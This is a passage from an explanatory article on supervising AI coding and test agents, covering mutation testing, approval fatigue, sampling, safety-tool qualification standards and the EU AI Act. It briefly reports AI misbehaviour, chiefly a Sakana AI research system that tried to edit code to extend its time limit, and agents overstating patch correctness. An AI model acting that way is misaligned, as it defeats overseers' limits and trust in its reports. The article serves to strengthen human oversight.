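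| Test strategy | What does this technique miss? | Add a few tests designed in another way |
| Claim | Could the test pass if the claim were false? | Plant a fault that makes the claim false |
| Reason | Is the stated need real? | Look up the requirement or past fault it cites |
| Evidence | Does it concern this claim and this version? | Match the log's input and version to the claim |
| Test argument | Why does the evidence support the claim? | Write out the warrant and look for a counterexample |
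| Test execution | What failed, timed out or never ran? | Compare the runner's results with the full list of tests |
| Oracle | Where did the expected result come from? | Work it out from the requirement before seeing the output |
| Delegation | Did the other agent cover the whole task? | Compare its inputs with the scope and rerun a sample |
| Regeneration | What did the old suite check that the new one doesn't? | Run both suites on both versions |
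| Escalation | Would the agent ask for help when it should? | Give it a test that contradicts the rules |
| Maintenance | Does the updated test keep its original purpose? | Restore the fault it was written to catch |

Some rows overlap. For example, a wrong expected price can also be a problem with the claim or the evidence. Finding a check that could contradict the agent is more important than choosing the right label.

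### Making a test fail

Mark Seemann, writing on the ploeh blog in February, describes the difficulty of evaluating tests "we never wrote, and that we never saw fail". The simplest remedy is to make such a test fail on purpose. The supervisor changes a copy of the program so that the claim is false, then runs the test. The test should fail, and its message should mention the wrong price, not a typing mistake that stopped the program from starting.

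A supervisor can't confirm that a test works just by changing its expected value. In the `checkout` example, where a mock always supplied a price of 90, changing the expected "Charged 90" to "Charged 91" would make the test fail, which would show that the comparison works. But the original test would still pass if the discount rule inside `total` were broken. A reader of Seemann's post suggests having the model record its verification steps with each change, so that software can repeat them.

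When a test accompanies a repair, the best fault to check it against is the one the repair fixed, because somebody really made that mistake. The supervisor puts back the code from before the repair and checks that the test fails. Cuadron and Gupta applied this rule when building their benchmark, keeping a change only if its new tests failed before the change and passed after it.

Inputs should sometimes come from another source, such as a customer's complaint, last month's orders or an example from the shop's manager. The supervisor should write down the expected price before looking at the program's answer. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which making people engage with a task before they saw the AI's answer reduced overreliance but took more effort.

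A second reviewer, whether a person or an agent, should judge the work without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI that evaluated reviews of scientific papers. Once it came to think that one reviewer was discussing the wrong paper, it applied nearly identical reasoning to everything else from that reviewer. A team can avoid this by starting a new conversation for each claim.

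The wording of the request also affects the answer. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate the probability that patches by the same models were correct. Their estimates averaged between 61% and 77%, but only 22% to 35% of the patches worked. Asking the models to look for bugs first reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

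In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of success. A reviewer told to find problems noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the required field and gave the patch 25%, and the patch did fail. But the bug-finding instruction lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates about equally for good and bad patches, so the lower estimates were no better at telling them apart. The specific fault a reviewer names is more useful than the percentage, because the supervisor can test for it.

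### Ten planted faults

Mutation testing makes many tests fail on purpose and counts how often this works. Suppose the shop has corrected its discount function:

```
def total(amount):
    if amount < 0:
        raise ValueError("negative amount")
    if amount >= 200:
        return amount * 0.8
    if amount >= 100:
        return amount * 0.9
    return amount
```

An agent writes four tests, for orders of −€5 (an error), €50, €150 and €500. The tests run every line and branch, so coverage is 100%. The supervisor then plants ten faults, one at a time.

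| Planted fault | Result | Test that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the check for negative amounts | Detected | −€5 |
| Change the 20% discount to 10% | Detected | €500 |
| Change the 10% discount to 20% | Detected | €150 |
| Return 0 for orders without a discount | Detected | €50 |
| Reject zero as well as negative amounts | Missed | €0, to be added |
| Reject only amounts below −€1 | Missed | −€1, to be added |
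| Start the 20% discount just above €200 | Missed | €200, to be added |
| Start the 20% discount at €300 | Missed | €200, to be added |
| Start the 10% discount just above €100 | Missed | €100, to be added |
| Start the 10% discount at €110 | Missed | €100, to be added |

The suite detects four of the ten faults. The six it misses all move a boundary, and the agent tested only values well inside each range. With four more tests, at −€1, €0, €100 and €200, the suite detects all ten. The list of missed faults is more useful than the 40% score because it shows which tests to write.

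A suite that catches every planted fault can still fail to reveal that a rule, such as a maximum discount, was never implemented, because planted faults only change existing code. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) argues that planted faults must also resemble real mistakes. If they don't, catching them is weak evidence that the suite can detect real faults.

Seemann also points out that the procedure is slow, because every fault needs its own test run. With 1,000 faults and a suite that takes ten minutes, testing them all takes almost a week on one machine. A supervisor can instead plant a handful of faults in the code that has just changed. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) proposes showing a model the code and its tests, so that it plants faults the tests are likely to miss. The paper recommends treating these faults as suggestions for stronger tests, since they may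 not be real defects.

### Planted faults at Meta

Meta uses planted faults to generate tests as well as to judge them. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACH, which starts from a concern such as an earlier privacy fault. A language model plants a similar fault in the code. If the existing tests miss the fault, and another check doesn't find the faulty version equivalent to the original, the model writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the faulty version.

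The test-generation tool ACH went through 10,795 classes, or units of code, and produced 571 tests. Of these, 277 ran only lines that existing tests already ran, so a tool that kept only tests with extra coverage would have discarded them. Each test came with an example of a fault it catches, which engineers said helped them understand the test.

Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests at two events and accepted 73%. The rate was 90% at Messenger but 56% at WhatsApp, although WhatsApp's engineers found the tests at least as relevant to privacy as Messenger's did. Foster and colleagues suspect that a difference in team culture explains the gap. The engineers considered only 36% of the tests relevant to privacy and accepted many others because they covered awkward cases or added coverage. The acceptance rate therefore measures how useful the engineers thought the tests were, and the study doesn't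 report how many faults the tests later caught.

Equivalent mutants used computing time but not engineers' time, because ACH showed engineers only tests that had already detected the fault they were written to catch. The model sometimes added a comment about a bug without changing the code, which misled the check for equivalence. On its own, that check found 47% of the equivalent mutants. Removing added comments and discarding mutants identical to the original code before the check raised this to 96%.

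Becker and colleagues describe a later Meta system that uses planted faults to predict what might go wrong with a risky change. A model infers the purpose of the change, lists ways it could fail and plants those faults in the old version of the code. The model then writes tests that detect those faults, and the system runs the tests on the new version. At least one test failed for 7.9% of the changes, compared with 1.6% when ACH wrote its tests without seeing the change.

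Most of these failures are false alarms, so Becker and colleagues also consider how long each one takes to dismiss. An engineer can quickly say whether a value that used to be true should now be false. Checking whether a large data structure should have a new order takes much longer, so the system needs stronger evidence before it sends an engineer that question. A supervisor who passes doubtful results to colleagues likewise needs stronger evidence for the ones that take longer to check.

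### After a failed challenge

A failed challenge leaves the claim unsupported, so the supervisor should withdraw it from the report until somebody finds the cause, and any release that depends on it has to wait. The program may still be correct, because the supervisor may have misread the pricing rule, or the planted fault may not have changed how the program behaves.

The agent then needs the evidence as well as the verdict. Agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when Cuadron and Gupta told them only that verification had failed, and between a quarter and a half when also told which test had failed. Reporting only that verification had failed, after every failure, raised the share of 20-request projects that ended correctly from 51% to 59%. It also raised the share of projects in which a previously passing test failed along the way by 3 to 9 percentage points. After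 a repair, the supervisor should therefore rerun the older tests as well as the challenge. The supervisor should also try a new input, in case the repair works only for the one the agent saw.

Other results may rest on the same mistake. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiments, a request failed about twice as often when it built on an undetected error, while a repaired error did no further harm. Which results to withdraw depends on the cause:

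| Why the claim failed | What else to withdraw |
|---|---|
| The agent read "from €100" as "above €100" | Every expected price based on that reading, perhaps including the one at €200 |
| A mock had replaced `total` | Every claim about prices from tests that use the same mock |
| The log came from an older version | Every result from that run, until the tests pass on the current version |

The supervisor should record the claim, the challenge and who chose it, the result, the program version, the decision, and any other results withdrawn. For the discount, the entry might read: "Claim: 10% off from €100. Challenge: manager's order of €100, expected €90. Result on version b72c: €100. Claim rejected, four other boundary tests withdrawn, release stopped."

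The supervisor should also record challenges that a claim survives. Enoiu suggests measuring how often people challenge an agent's output, override it or accept an incorrect claim. If the agent's claims survive all of forty challenges, the agent may be very reliable or the challenges may be too easy. Repeating a few of them on a copy of the program with a planted fault would help the supervisor tell which.

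## Human attention and the decisions kept for people

Challenging a claim properly takes a few minutes of full attention. A supervisor can do that for ten claims a week, but an agent that changes hundreds of tests a week makes more claims than anyone could challenge. Most of the claims are also correct, and people are bad at reviewing long stretches of work with nothing wrong in it.

### Why watching is harder than doing

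The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that automation can leave people with the hardest part of the job, monitoring a system they no longer operate. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) draws on her further point that the less often a system fails, the less practice people get at catching the failures that remain. A tester who writes tests for the shop's discounts every week knows that mistakes tend to occur at boundary values such as €100, but may no longer think to test them after a year of approving an agent's tests.

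Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) treated automation as a matter of degree, ranging from a machine that suggests actions for a person to choose from to one that acts independently. Wu and colleagues cite this paper for the idea that the degree of automation should match the consequences of an error.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) warns that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. Suppose an agent makes 20 changes a day. If one in ten is bad, the supervisor has to catch two bad changes every day and stays alert. If one in 500 is bad, the supervisor has to catch one every 25 working days, after approving 499 good ones, and can't count on still being alert. The more reliable agent is still preferable, because the other one makes 50 bad changes in the same period.

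Testers already trusted automation before agents arrived. Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm, in *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing* (2024), surveyed 60 practitioners. They found that 40% relied solely on the results of their automated regression tests, but 76% ran tests by hand before or after automating them. Most (70%) accepted that prior beliefs influenced their own testing, although they tended to notice such biases more in other people.

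The same study included an experiment in which 12 people, all with or working towards a doctorate, rolled dice and tried to work out how an instructor turned each roll into a number. The rule was to count only the dots around a central dot, so a five was worth four and a six nothing. Participants settled on theories early and then chose rolls to confirm them. Once somebody suggested that the dice stood for the numeric codes of letters, that idea dominated the discussion. The experiment didn't involve AI, but a supervisor who reads an agent's explanation before looking at the code also starts with a theory they didn't come up with. Time pressure probably makes this worse, since it significantly increased testers' tendency to look for confirmation in the experiments reported in *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (2023).

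### Supervisory engineering work

Supervision also takes up a growing part of the job. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 158 professional engineers in October 2024 and 101 in April 2025, including 95 who answered both times. By the second survey, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used an assistant. Reviewing code was the only one of the survey's six tasks on which engineers reported spending more time on average.

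Between the surveys, the balance of work shifted significantly from creating (designing, writing and refactoring) towards verifying (reviewing, testing and debugging), although none of the six tasks changed significantly on its own. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing an AI, evaluating its output and correcting it. Much of the directing happens before or while the AI works, so the term covers more than extra reviewing. Engineers felt more productive, but many reported that their concentration and mental effort had got worse.

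These findings are perceptions. In the sample, 41% of the first group lived in New Zealand, and the second survey predates most of today's agents. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, suspects that better models have only accelerated the shift. Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026 fits that view. Although 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. Half admitted that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

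### What people approve and when they step in

The simplest safeguard is to make the agent ask before it acts. Users of Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the agent. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A more direct test gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command.

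Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. An automatic check blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%). Testers caught six that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 943 and still missed 110. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline "approval fatigue", but fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers missed about five in six even early in a session.

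Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most approvals with its own automatic check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. But Wu and colleagues also found that developers pay little attention to approvals. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, not significantly different from 67% among the rest. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help. The share was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice, and 43% among those who didn't. Heavier users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

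Many people instead let the agent run and stop it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work in response to a message. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which it may be, but the figures don't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments.

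*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns in a public collection of sessions. In 45.7% of turns, users objected after the agent had finished, by correcting it or reporting a failure. Objecting afterwards works well for a bad test, which an agent can rewrite, but not for an email already sent to a customer.

### Three ways to stay in control

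**Approval before each action** is the only one of the three methods that can, in principle, stop every mistake. It also produces the most requests, and people pay less attention to them as the number grows. An automatic check is better suited to reviewing every action, with a person deciding the few cases it blocks. Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

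With **approval at set points**, people make fewer but larger decisions, such as whether to accept a test plan or a list of changed expected values. They seem to read these. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of requests to act, although plans may also give them more to disagree with. However, an agent can depart from an approved plan. Passi and Singh describe an automated research system from Sakana AI that ran into a time limit during testing and tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Reviewing a plan that said "stay within the time limit" would not have revealed this problem.

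**Monitoring with a power to intervene** leaves the agent free to work, and suits long jobs on an isolated copy. In Passi and Singh's account, a person can intervene usefully only with adequate knowledge of the system, a view of what it is doing and real control over it. The supervisor also has to be watching while the agent works, because some actions can't be undone later. In Anthropic's data from early 2026, 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions overnight would take about eight of this kind. A test agent's share could be much lower or higher, depending on its access.

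In a sensible arrangement, software checks every action, while people approve actions at a few set points and monitor the rest through a log they can read later. However, only 20% of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did.

### Designing the checks instead of reading everything

If people can't read all the output, they could instead work on what produces and checks it. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, distinguishes people "in the loop", who inspect and correct each result, from people "on the loop", who improve the instructions and checks around the agent. Suppose an agent writes a test that expects a €100 order to cost €100, when the pricing rules reduce it to €90. Someone in the loop corrects that expected price, while someone on the loop adds a check that compares every expected price with the pricing rules,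 which also catches the next such mistake.

This is a strong argument, because an automatic check works as well on the thousandth test as on the first. Fowler discusses a more radical version by Ankit Jain, who thinks people should stop reviewing code and instead define what counts as acceptable, set permissions and rely on further layers of checks. Fowler is uneasy about this, partly because precise code can express an intention better than a description in ordinary language.

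Bainbridge's objection is stronger. People learn which checks to write by writing tests, reading failures and tracing faults to their causes. Somebody who has never seen a discount rule fail at its boundary won't think to check for it. Once agents do all that work, the people who design the checks rely on experience they are no longer adding to, and their successors never gain it. Morris expects agents to suggest improvements to the checks and eventually make them, which would leave people even less practice.

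There is little evidence that testers are losing skill. Appiah (2026), in *Developer Productivity in the Age of Generative AI*, interviewed 12 senior engineers and found anxiety about losing skills, but anxiety doesn't show that skill has been lost. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers chose to work without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. A team can make this routine by having each supervisor write some tests by hand and trace a few failures to their causes without help every month. This takes little effort and is worth doing before anyone has measured a loss, because a team would probably notice the loss only when it needed the skill.

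### Who decides what

How much freedom an agent gets currently depends more on who is using it than on the activity. In Wu and colleagues' data, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2.1%. More developers (53%) gave agents high autonomy in testing than in any other activity. But testing includes both running a harmless check and deleting the only test of a safety feature, so a team needs rules for particular actions.

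The following table is one way to divide the decisions for the shop.

| Action | What a mistake can do | Can it be undone? | Who decides | What triggers escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a test on an isolated copy | Waste time or give a misleading result | Yes, by discarding the copy | The agent | An attempt to reach anything outside the copy, or a cost above the limit |
| Add a test | Enforce a fault or check nothing | Yes, but people may rely on it until somebody notices | The agent, with random review | An expected result with no source except the program |
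| Change an expected value | Hide a fault | Yes, once somebody notices | The supervisor, or the manager responsible for the rule | Every change |
| Delete or skip a test | Leave a feature unchecked | Yes, but no failure will prompt anyone to restore it | The supervisor | Every deletion or skip |
| Change a shared system | Damage other people's data or work | Sometimes | The system's owner, before the agent gets access | Every change outside the agreed limits |
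| Release the software | Charge customers the wrong price | Rarely in full | The person responsible for the release | Every release, with a stop if a claim it depends on has failed |

The two middle rows need approval even though both actions are easy to reverse, because people may not notice that anything needs reversing. Version control can restore a deleted test in seconds, but that helps only if somebody knows the test is missing.

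Asking a supervisor to approve every changed value separately could again produce too many requests. Suppose the shop raises all its prices by 3%, and 200 expected values change. A supervisor who has to click 200 times will stop reading. It is better to approve the 3% increase once and let software check that each new value is 3% above the old one. If 197 are, the supervisor only has to examine the other three. Each request should also show the old value, the new one and the rule behind the change. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected code differences approved several kinds of risky action more carefully, but nobody has shown that a better display would make other people more careful.

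Safety regulations may settle some of these decisions in advance. For the rest, the person deciding needs the time and authority to say no. Passi and Singh warn that people who lack that time and authority mainly serve to take the blame.

### When the agent doesn't ask for help

Enoiu lists trusting an agent to ask for help as one of twelve kinds of overreliance. In the logs that Baumann and colleagues studied, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. By contrast, Anthropic's own usage study from February found that Claude asked more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The studies cover different groups of users, and neither shows that the agent asked at the right moments.

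The triggers in the table therefore shouldn't depend on the agent's judgement. Software can detect that an expected value has changed, that the suite has fewer tests than yesterday, that a failed test passed on a retry, or that the agent has tried a login it wasn't given. It can then hold back the change and notify a named person. If that person doesn't answer, the change should stay on hold while the agent continues with other work, because treating silence as consent would let changes through whenever the person is away.

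Software is much worse at detecting a misunderstanding. This matters because 65% of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they had stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, compared with 34% who had done so over a risky command. An agent that reads "orders from €100" as "orders above €100" may not detect any ambiguity to ask about. One remedy is to have the agent state its interpretation before it starts, with an example at each boundary, such as "An order of exactly €100 costs €100." The shop's manager can then correct the mistake in seconds, even if the agent hasn't detected it.

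### How much a random sample can find

The table leaves new tests to the agent, with random review. Suppose 2% of a large number of changes are bad, and a supervisor inspects 50 chosen at random. Each has a 98% chance of being good, so the chance that all 50 are good is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times:

**chance of finding at least one bad change = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%**

To raise the chance to 95%, the supervisor has to inspect 149 changes. Both figures assume that the supervisor recognises every bad change they inspect, which the evidence contradicts. Programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study recognised only 49% of incorrect assertions. On a different task, testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

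| Share of bad changes the reviewer recognises | Chance of finding at least one in 50 | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64% | 149 |
| Half | 39% | 299 |
| 13.6% | 13% | About 1,100 |

A team can estimate its own share by mixing a few known bad changes into the sample. If the supervisor catches five out of ten, the second row applies. The planted changes also give the supervisor something to find during quiet weeks. They have to stay out of the real suite, and the supervisor should know that some changes will be planted, but not which ones.

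A sample with no bad changes is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the supervisor recognizes every bad change, finding none in a sample of 50 is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of almost 6%. If 20 of 1,000 changes are bad, a sample of 50 contains one of them on average, and catching it leaves the other 19 in place. The supervisor should then look for the same mistake in all changes of that kind, which software can often do once somebody has described the mistake.

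Sampling works for changes that each do little harm, because the supervisor needs only an estimate of the overall error rate to decide whether the agent can continue. It is unsuitable where a single mistake matters. Suppose the 1,000 changes consist of 970 new tests, 20 changed expected values and ten deletions, and one deletion has removed the only test that the shop rejects negative amounts. A random sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including that deletion. If the supervisor instead reads all 30 changed values and deletions, plus a random 50 of the new tests, the bad deletion is certain to be among the 80 items inspected. The list of 30 has to come from the file history, because a deletion that the agent describes as "tidying up" would otherwise fall into the group that the supervisor only samples.

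## Test agents in safety-regulated software

A random sample can miss the one deletion that matters, and in a car or an aircraft a single undetected fault can kill someone. Makers of cars, trains, aircraft and medical devices therefore have to show that a product is acceptably safe before people use it. They do this with a safety argument, a documented chain of claims that connects that overall claim to individual pieces of evidence. Test results make up much of that evidence. An assessor who took no part in development examines the argument and can reject it.

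### Where an agent's tests enter the argument

The main functional-safety standard for road vehicles is ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018. Under it, the maker rates each hazard, such as a van's powered sliding door opening above 5 km/h, by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether people could control it. The ratings determine how rigorous the development and testing have to be. As *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) points out, the standard requires evidence for individual software components as well as for the whole system.

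*RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) describes this evidence as a chain with five links, and a test agent can damage any of them.

| Link | For the door | What an agent could get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The door stays closed above 5 km/h | Misread the limit |
| Implementation | The function `may_open` | Add a fault, if it can edit the code |
| Verification | Tests around 5 km/h | Omit a case or expect the wrong result |
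| Evidence | Results for the released version | Supply results from an older version |
| Clause of the standard | The rule on testing software units | Cite a clause that the evidence doesn't satisfy |

Here is a faulty version of the function:

```
def may_open(speed):
    return speed <= 5
```

The van's sensor supplies the speed in metres per second, so the limit of 5 means 18 km/h. An agent that sees only the code might write one test that expects `True` for 5 and another that expects `False` for 6. Both pass, but the first is fault-enforcing because it would fail if somebody corrected the unit. While such a test in the shop would lead to a few wrong prices and then a complaint, here it supports a false safety claim, because the door can open at 10 km/h.

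Aircraft makers usually don't have to prove that their compiler is reliable, because tests of the finished software verify what the compiler produced, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020). If an agent weakens those tests, it also weakens the case for trusting the compiler.

### How existing rules treat software tools

Safety standards have dealt with unreliable tools for decades. Their terms differ, but they all base their requirements for a tool on what its mistakes could do and whether anyone would notice them.

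For cars, ISO 26262 gives a software tool two ratings, which together determine its tool confidence level (TCL). Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce a fault into the safety-related product nor cause one to be missed, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if the team can have high confidence that it will prevent or detect the tool's mistakes, TD2 if its confidence is medium, and TD3 if it is low.

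| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TI1** | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| **TI2** | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

The name is confusing because TCL3 applies when the team has the least reason for confidence and needs the most evidence. Qualification is formal evidence that a tool is fit for a particular use, and a TCL1 tool doesn't need it. For the other levels, the team can point to experience with the tool, assess its maker's development process, validate it with tests, or choose a tool developed to a safety standard. ISO 26262 favours the last two methods for the most dangerous hazards.

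DO-330 sets out how to qualify tools for aviation software. The rigor required depends on the software's level, from A (most critical) to D, and on three criteria. The *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* from LDRA, which sells test tools, lists these criteria.

| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
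| 2: the tool could miss an error, and its results justify dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: the tool could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A tool at tool qualification level 1 (TQL-1) has to meet 76 objectives. A TQL-5 tool has to meet only 14, none of which requires evidence of how its maker built it. The Forum, a user group of the two bodies behind the aviation standards, stresses that a team needs to qualify a tool only if it replaces or automates required work and nobody verifies its output.

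The railway software standard EN 50128 and its 2023 successor, EN 50716, sort tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor for requirements, produces nothing that can end up in the running software. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so it can fail to reveal a fault but can't create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the running software.

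**Medical devices.** The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (February 2026) is non-binding guidance on software, including AI tools, that manufacturers use to make devices and manage their quality. It would cover an agent that tests the software running an infusion-pump factory. It gives no recommendations on verifying the pump's own code; for that, the FDA refers manufacturers to its older guidance on software validation.

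The FDA usually places test tools in a lower-risk group of "supporting" software. It reserves "high process risk" for features whose failure could foreseeably cause a quality problem that compromises safety. In one pair of its examples, software orders and delivers materials to a production line. The risk is intermediate if a qualified person checks the materials before use, but high if the software also does the checking. By the same reasoning, an agent that drafts tests for an engineer to check needs less assurance than one that decides alone whether oven control software is fit for production.

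### One agent, classified twice

Suppose a maker wants to use a test agent on the door software and is considering two plans: one where the agent only writes tests, and one where it may also edit the product's code to fix the faults it finds. The aviation row assumes level A software.

| Rules | Only writes tests | May also edit the product |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | TI2, because it could miss a fault. TCL1 to TCL3, depending on detection | TI2, because it could also add a fault. TCL1 is harder to justify |
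| DO-330 | Criterion 3, so TQL-5. If its tests justify dropping other work, such as a code review, criterion 2 and TQL-4 | Criterion 1, so TQL-1 |
| EN 50716 | T2 | T3 |

The aviation and railway rules put the two agents in different categories from the start. ISO 26262 puts both in TI2, so the result depends on who would catch a mistake. An agent that writes both the function and its tests may assume kilometres per hour in both, and the tests will pass. A tester who starts from the requirement and the sensor's data sheet would convert 10 km/h to 2.8 metres per second, test that value and expect the door to stay shut. The test would fail because the faulty function opens the door. The maker can therefore justify TD1 for the editing agent only if the tests that check its changes come from another source.

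An agent's access matters more than its instructions. The Forum describes TQL-5 tools as ones that cannot directly modify the product. An agent with write access to the door software doesn't fit that description, even if its instructions restrict it to test files. Removing the access takes much less work than defending a TQL-1 classification. *Agentic Agile-V* (2026) proposes an engineering process in which agents may help with device drivers and test code but may not bypass safety checks or tests on real hardware.

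### Qualifying a tool that keeps changing

Qualification applies to a particular tool in a particular use. ISO 26262 requires the team to record the tool's version and configuration, and the railway standards permit only justified versions of T2 and T3 tools. This works for a compiler, which behaves the same way until somebody installs a new version. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, its memory and a model that the provider may replace. Even if none of these change, the agent may write different tests in response to the same request.

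A team can fix some of this by running a downloadable model on its own machines, with fixed instructions and no memory of earlier jobs. The team can then state which version of the agent it used. But an assessor still can't infer from the agent's work on one requirement how it will handle the next.

A large trial could supply statistical evidence. Suppose a team wants 95% confidence that its agent writes a dangerously wrong test less than once in 1,000 attempts. It would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no dangerous tests, since an agent that wrote one in every 1,000 attempts on average would have about a 5% chance of producing none in that many (0.999^2,995 ≈ 0.05). The attempts would have to resemble the real work, and somebody would have to judge them all correctly. If the team switched to a newer model, it would need another trial or a good argument that the old results still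 applied.

An easier approach is to separate writing tests from running them. Once the agent has written a test and the team has frozen it, an ordinary test runner can execute it the same way every time. The assessor can then judge the test and the runner without predicting what the agent will do. Human testers aren't repeatable either, and nobody qualifies them as tools; their work is reviewed instead.

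### When checking the output is enough

Under the Forum's rule, a tool that could miss errors but not introduce them needs no qualification if somebody independently verifies its output, "including confirmation of the activity the tool is eliminating, reducing, or automating". If the agent chose which cases to test, the reviewer must therefore confirm that choice as well as the correctness of each test. For the door, someone has to list the necessary cases from the requirements and check them against the agent's tests to find gaps, such as the lack of a test for a broken speed sensor.

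Independent checking can replace qualification when the output is fixed, people or qualified tools can check all of it, and the check starts from the requirements. Besides a reviewer's signature, the check needs expected results worked out in advance and a few planted faults, because reviewers miss wrong tests. If two reviewers each miss half of the wrong tests, as the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study did, both will miss about a quarter of them even if their mistakes are independent. DO-330 discusses using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one, which suits checks such as measuring coverage.

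Checking is not enough if the agent's decisions take effect before anyone reviews them, for example if it chooses each night which tests to skip or decides that a timeout doesn't count as a failure. The team would then have to qualify the agent, which looks impractical while its model and memory keep changing. It is better to have ordinary software make those decisions, running every required test and treating a timeout as unresolved.

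A team can also leave the agent out of the safety argument. The Forum says that a tool needs no qualification if the team doesn't use it to show compliance with an objective. Engineers could complete all the required tests as before and let the agent search for further faults. A fault that an engineer confirms is real even if the agent is unreliable, and the team wouldn't use a lack of findings as evidence of safety. This is the sensible place for most makers to start, although it saves none of the required work.

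### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 14 won't apply to most test agents, although its requirements suit them well.

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a regulated product that needs an independent conformity assessment, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as certain decisions about employees. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a safety component is, or is intended to be, part of the product. An agent that tests a van's door software during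 development is not part of the van. Its failure could endanger passengers by letting a fault through, but the same is true of a compiler, which is not part of the van either.

The guidelines quote the definition of a safety component that applied before this summer's amendment. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the old definition risked making too many systems high-risk, so the new one is unlikely to cover development tools. The amendment also postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association.

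| What the agent does | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|
| Tests a product's software during development | Normally not |
| Runs inside a medical device and stops it from starting after a failed safety test | Yes, from August 2028, if the device needs an independent assessment |
| Does the same inside a car, train or aircraft | Not directly |
| Scores human testers to help decide on promotions | Yes, from December 2027 |

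Cars, trains and aircraft fall under a part of the Act that leaves the detailed requirements to each industry's rules. For aviation, Article 108, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, deals with future rules for AI safety components. For medical devices, the amendment lets the Commission limit a requirement where the device rules already give equal protection. Dividing the work among several agents probably wouldn't avoid the Act, because the draft guidelines also cover linked agents whose actions serve a high-risk purpose, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

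The Act can still affect the evidence an exempt test agent produces. If the product under test is a high-risk AI system, its technical documentation must include test logs and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.

### Who is responsible when the agent underperforms

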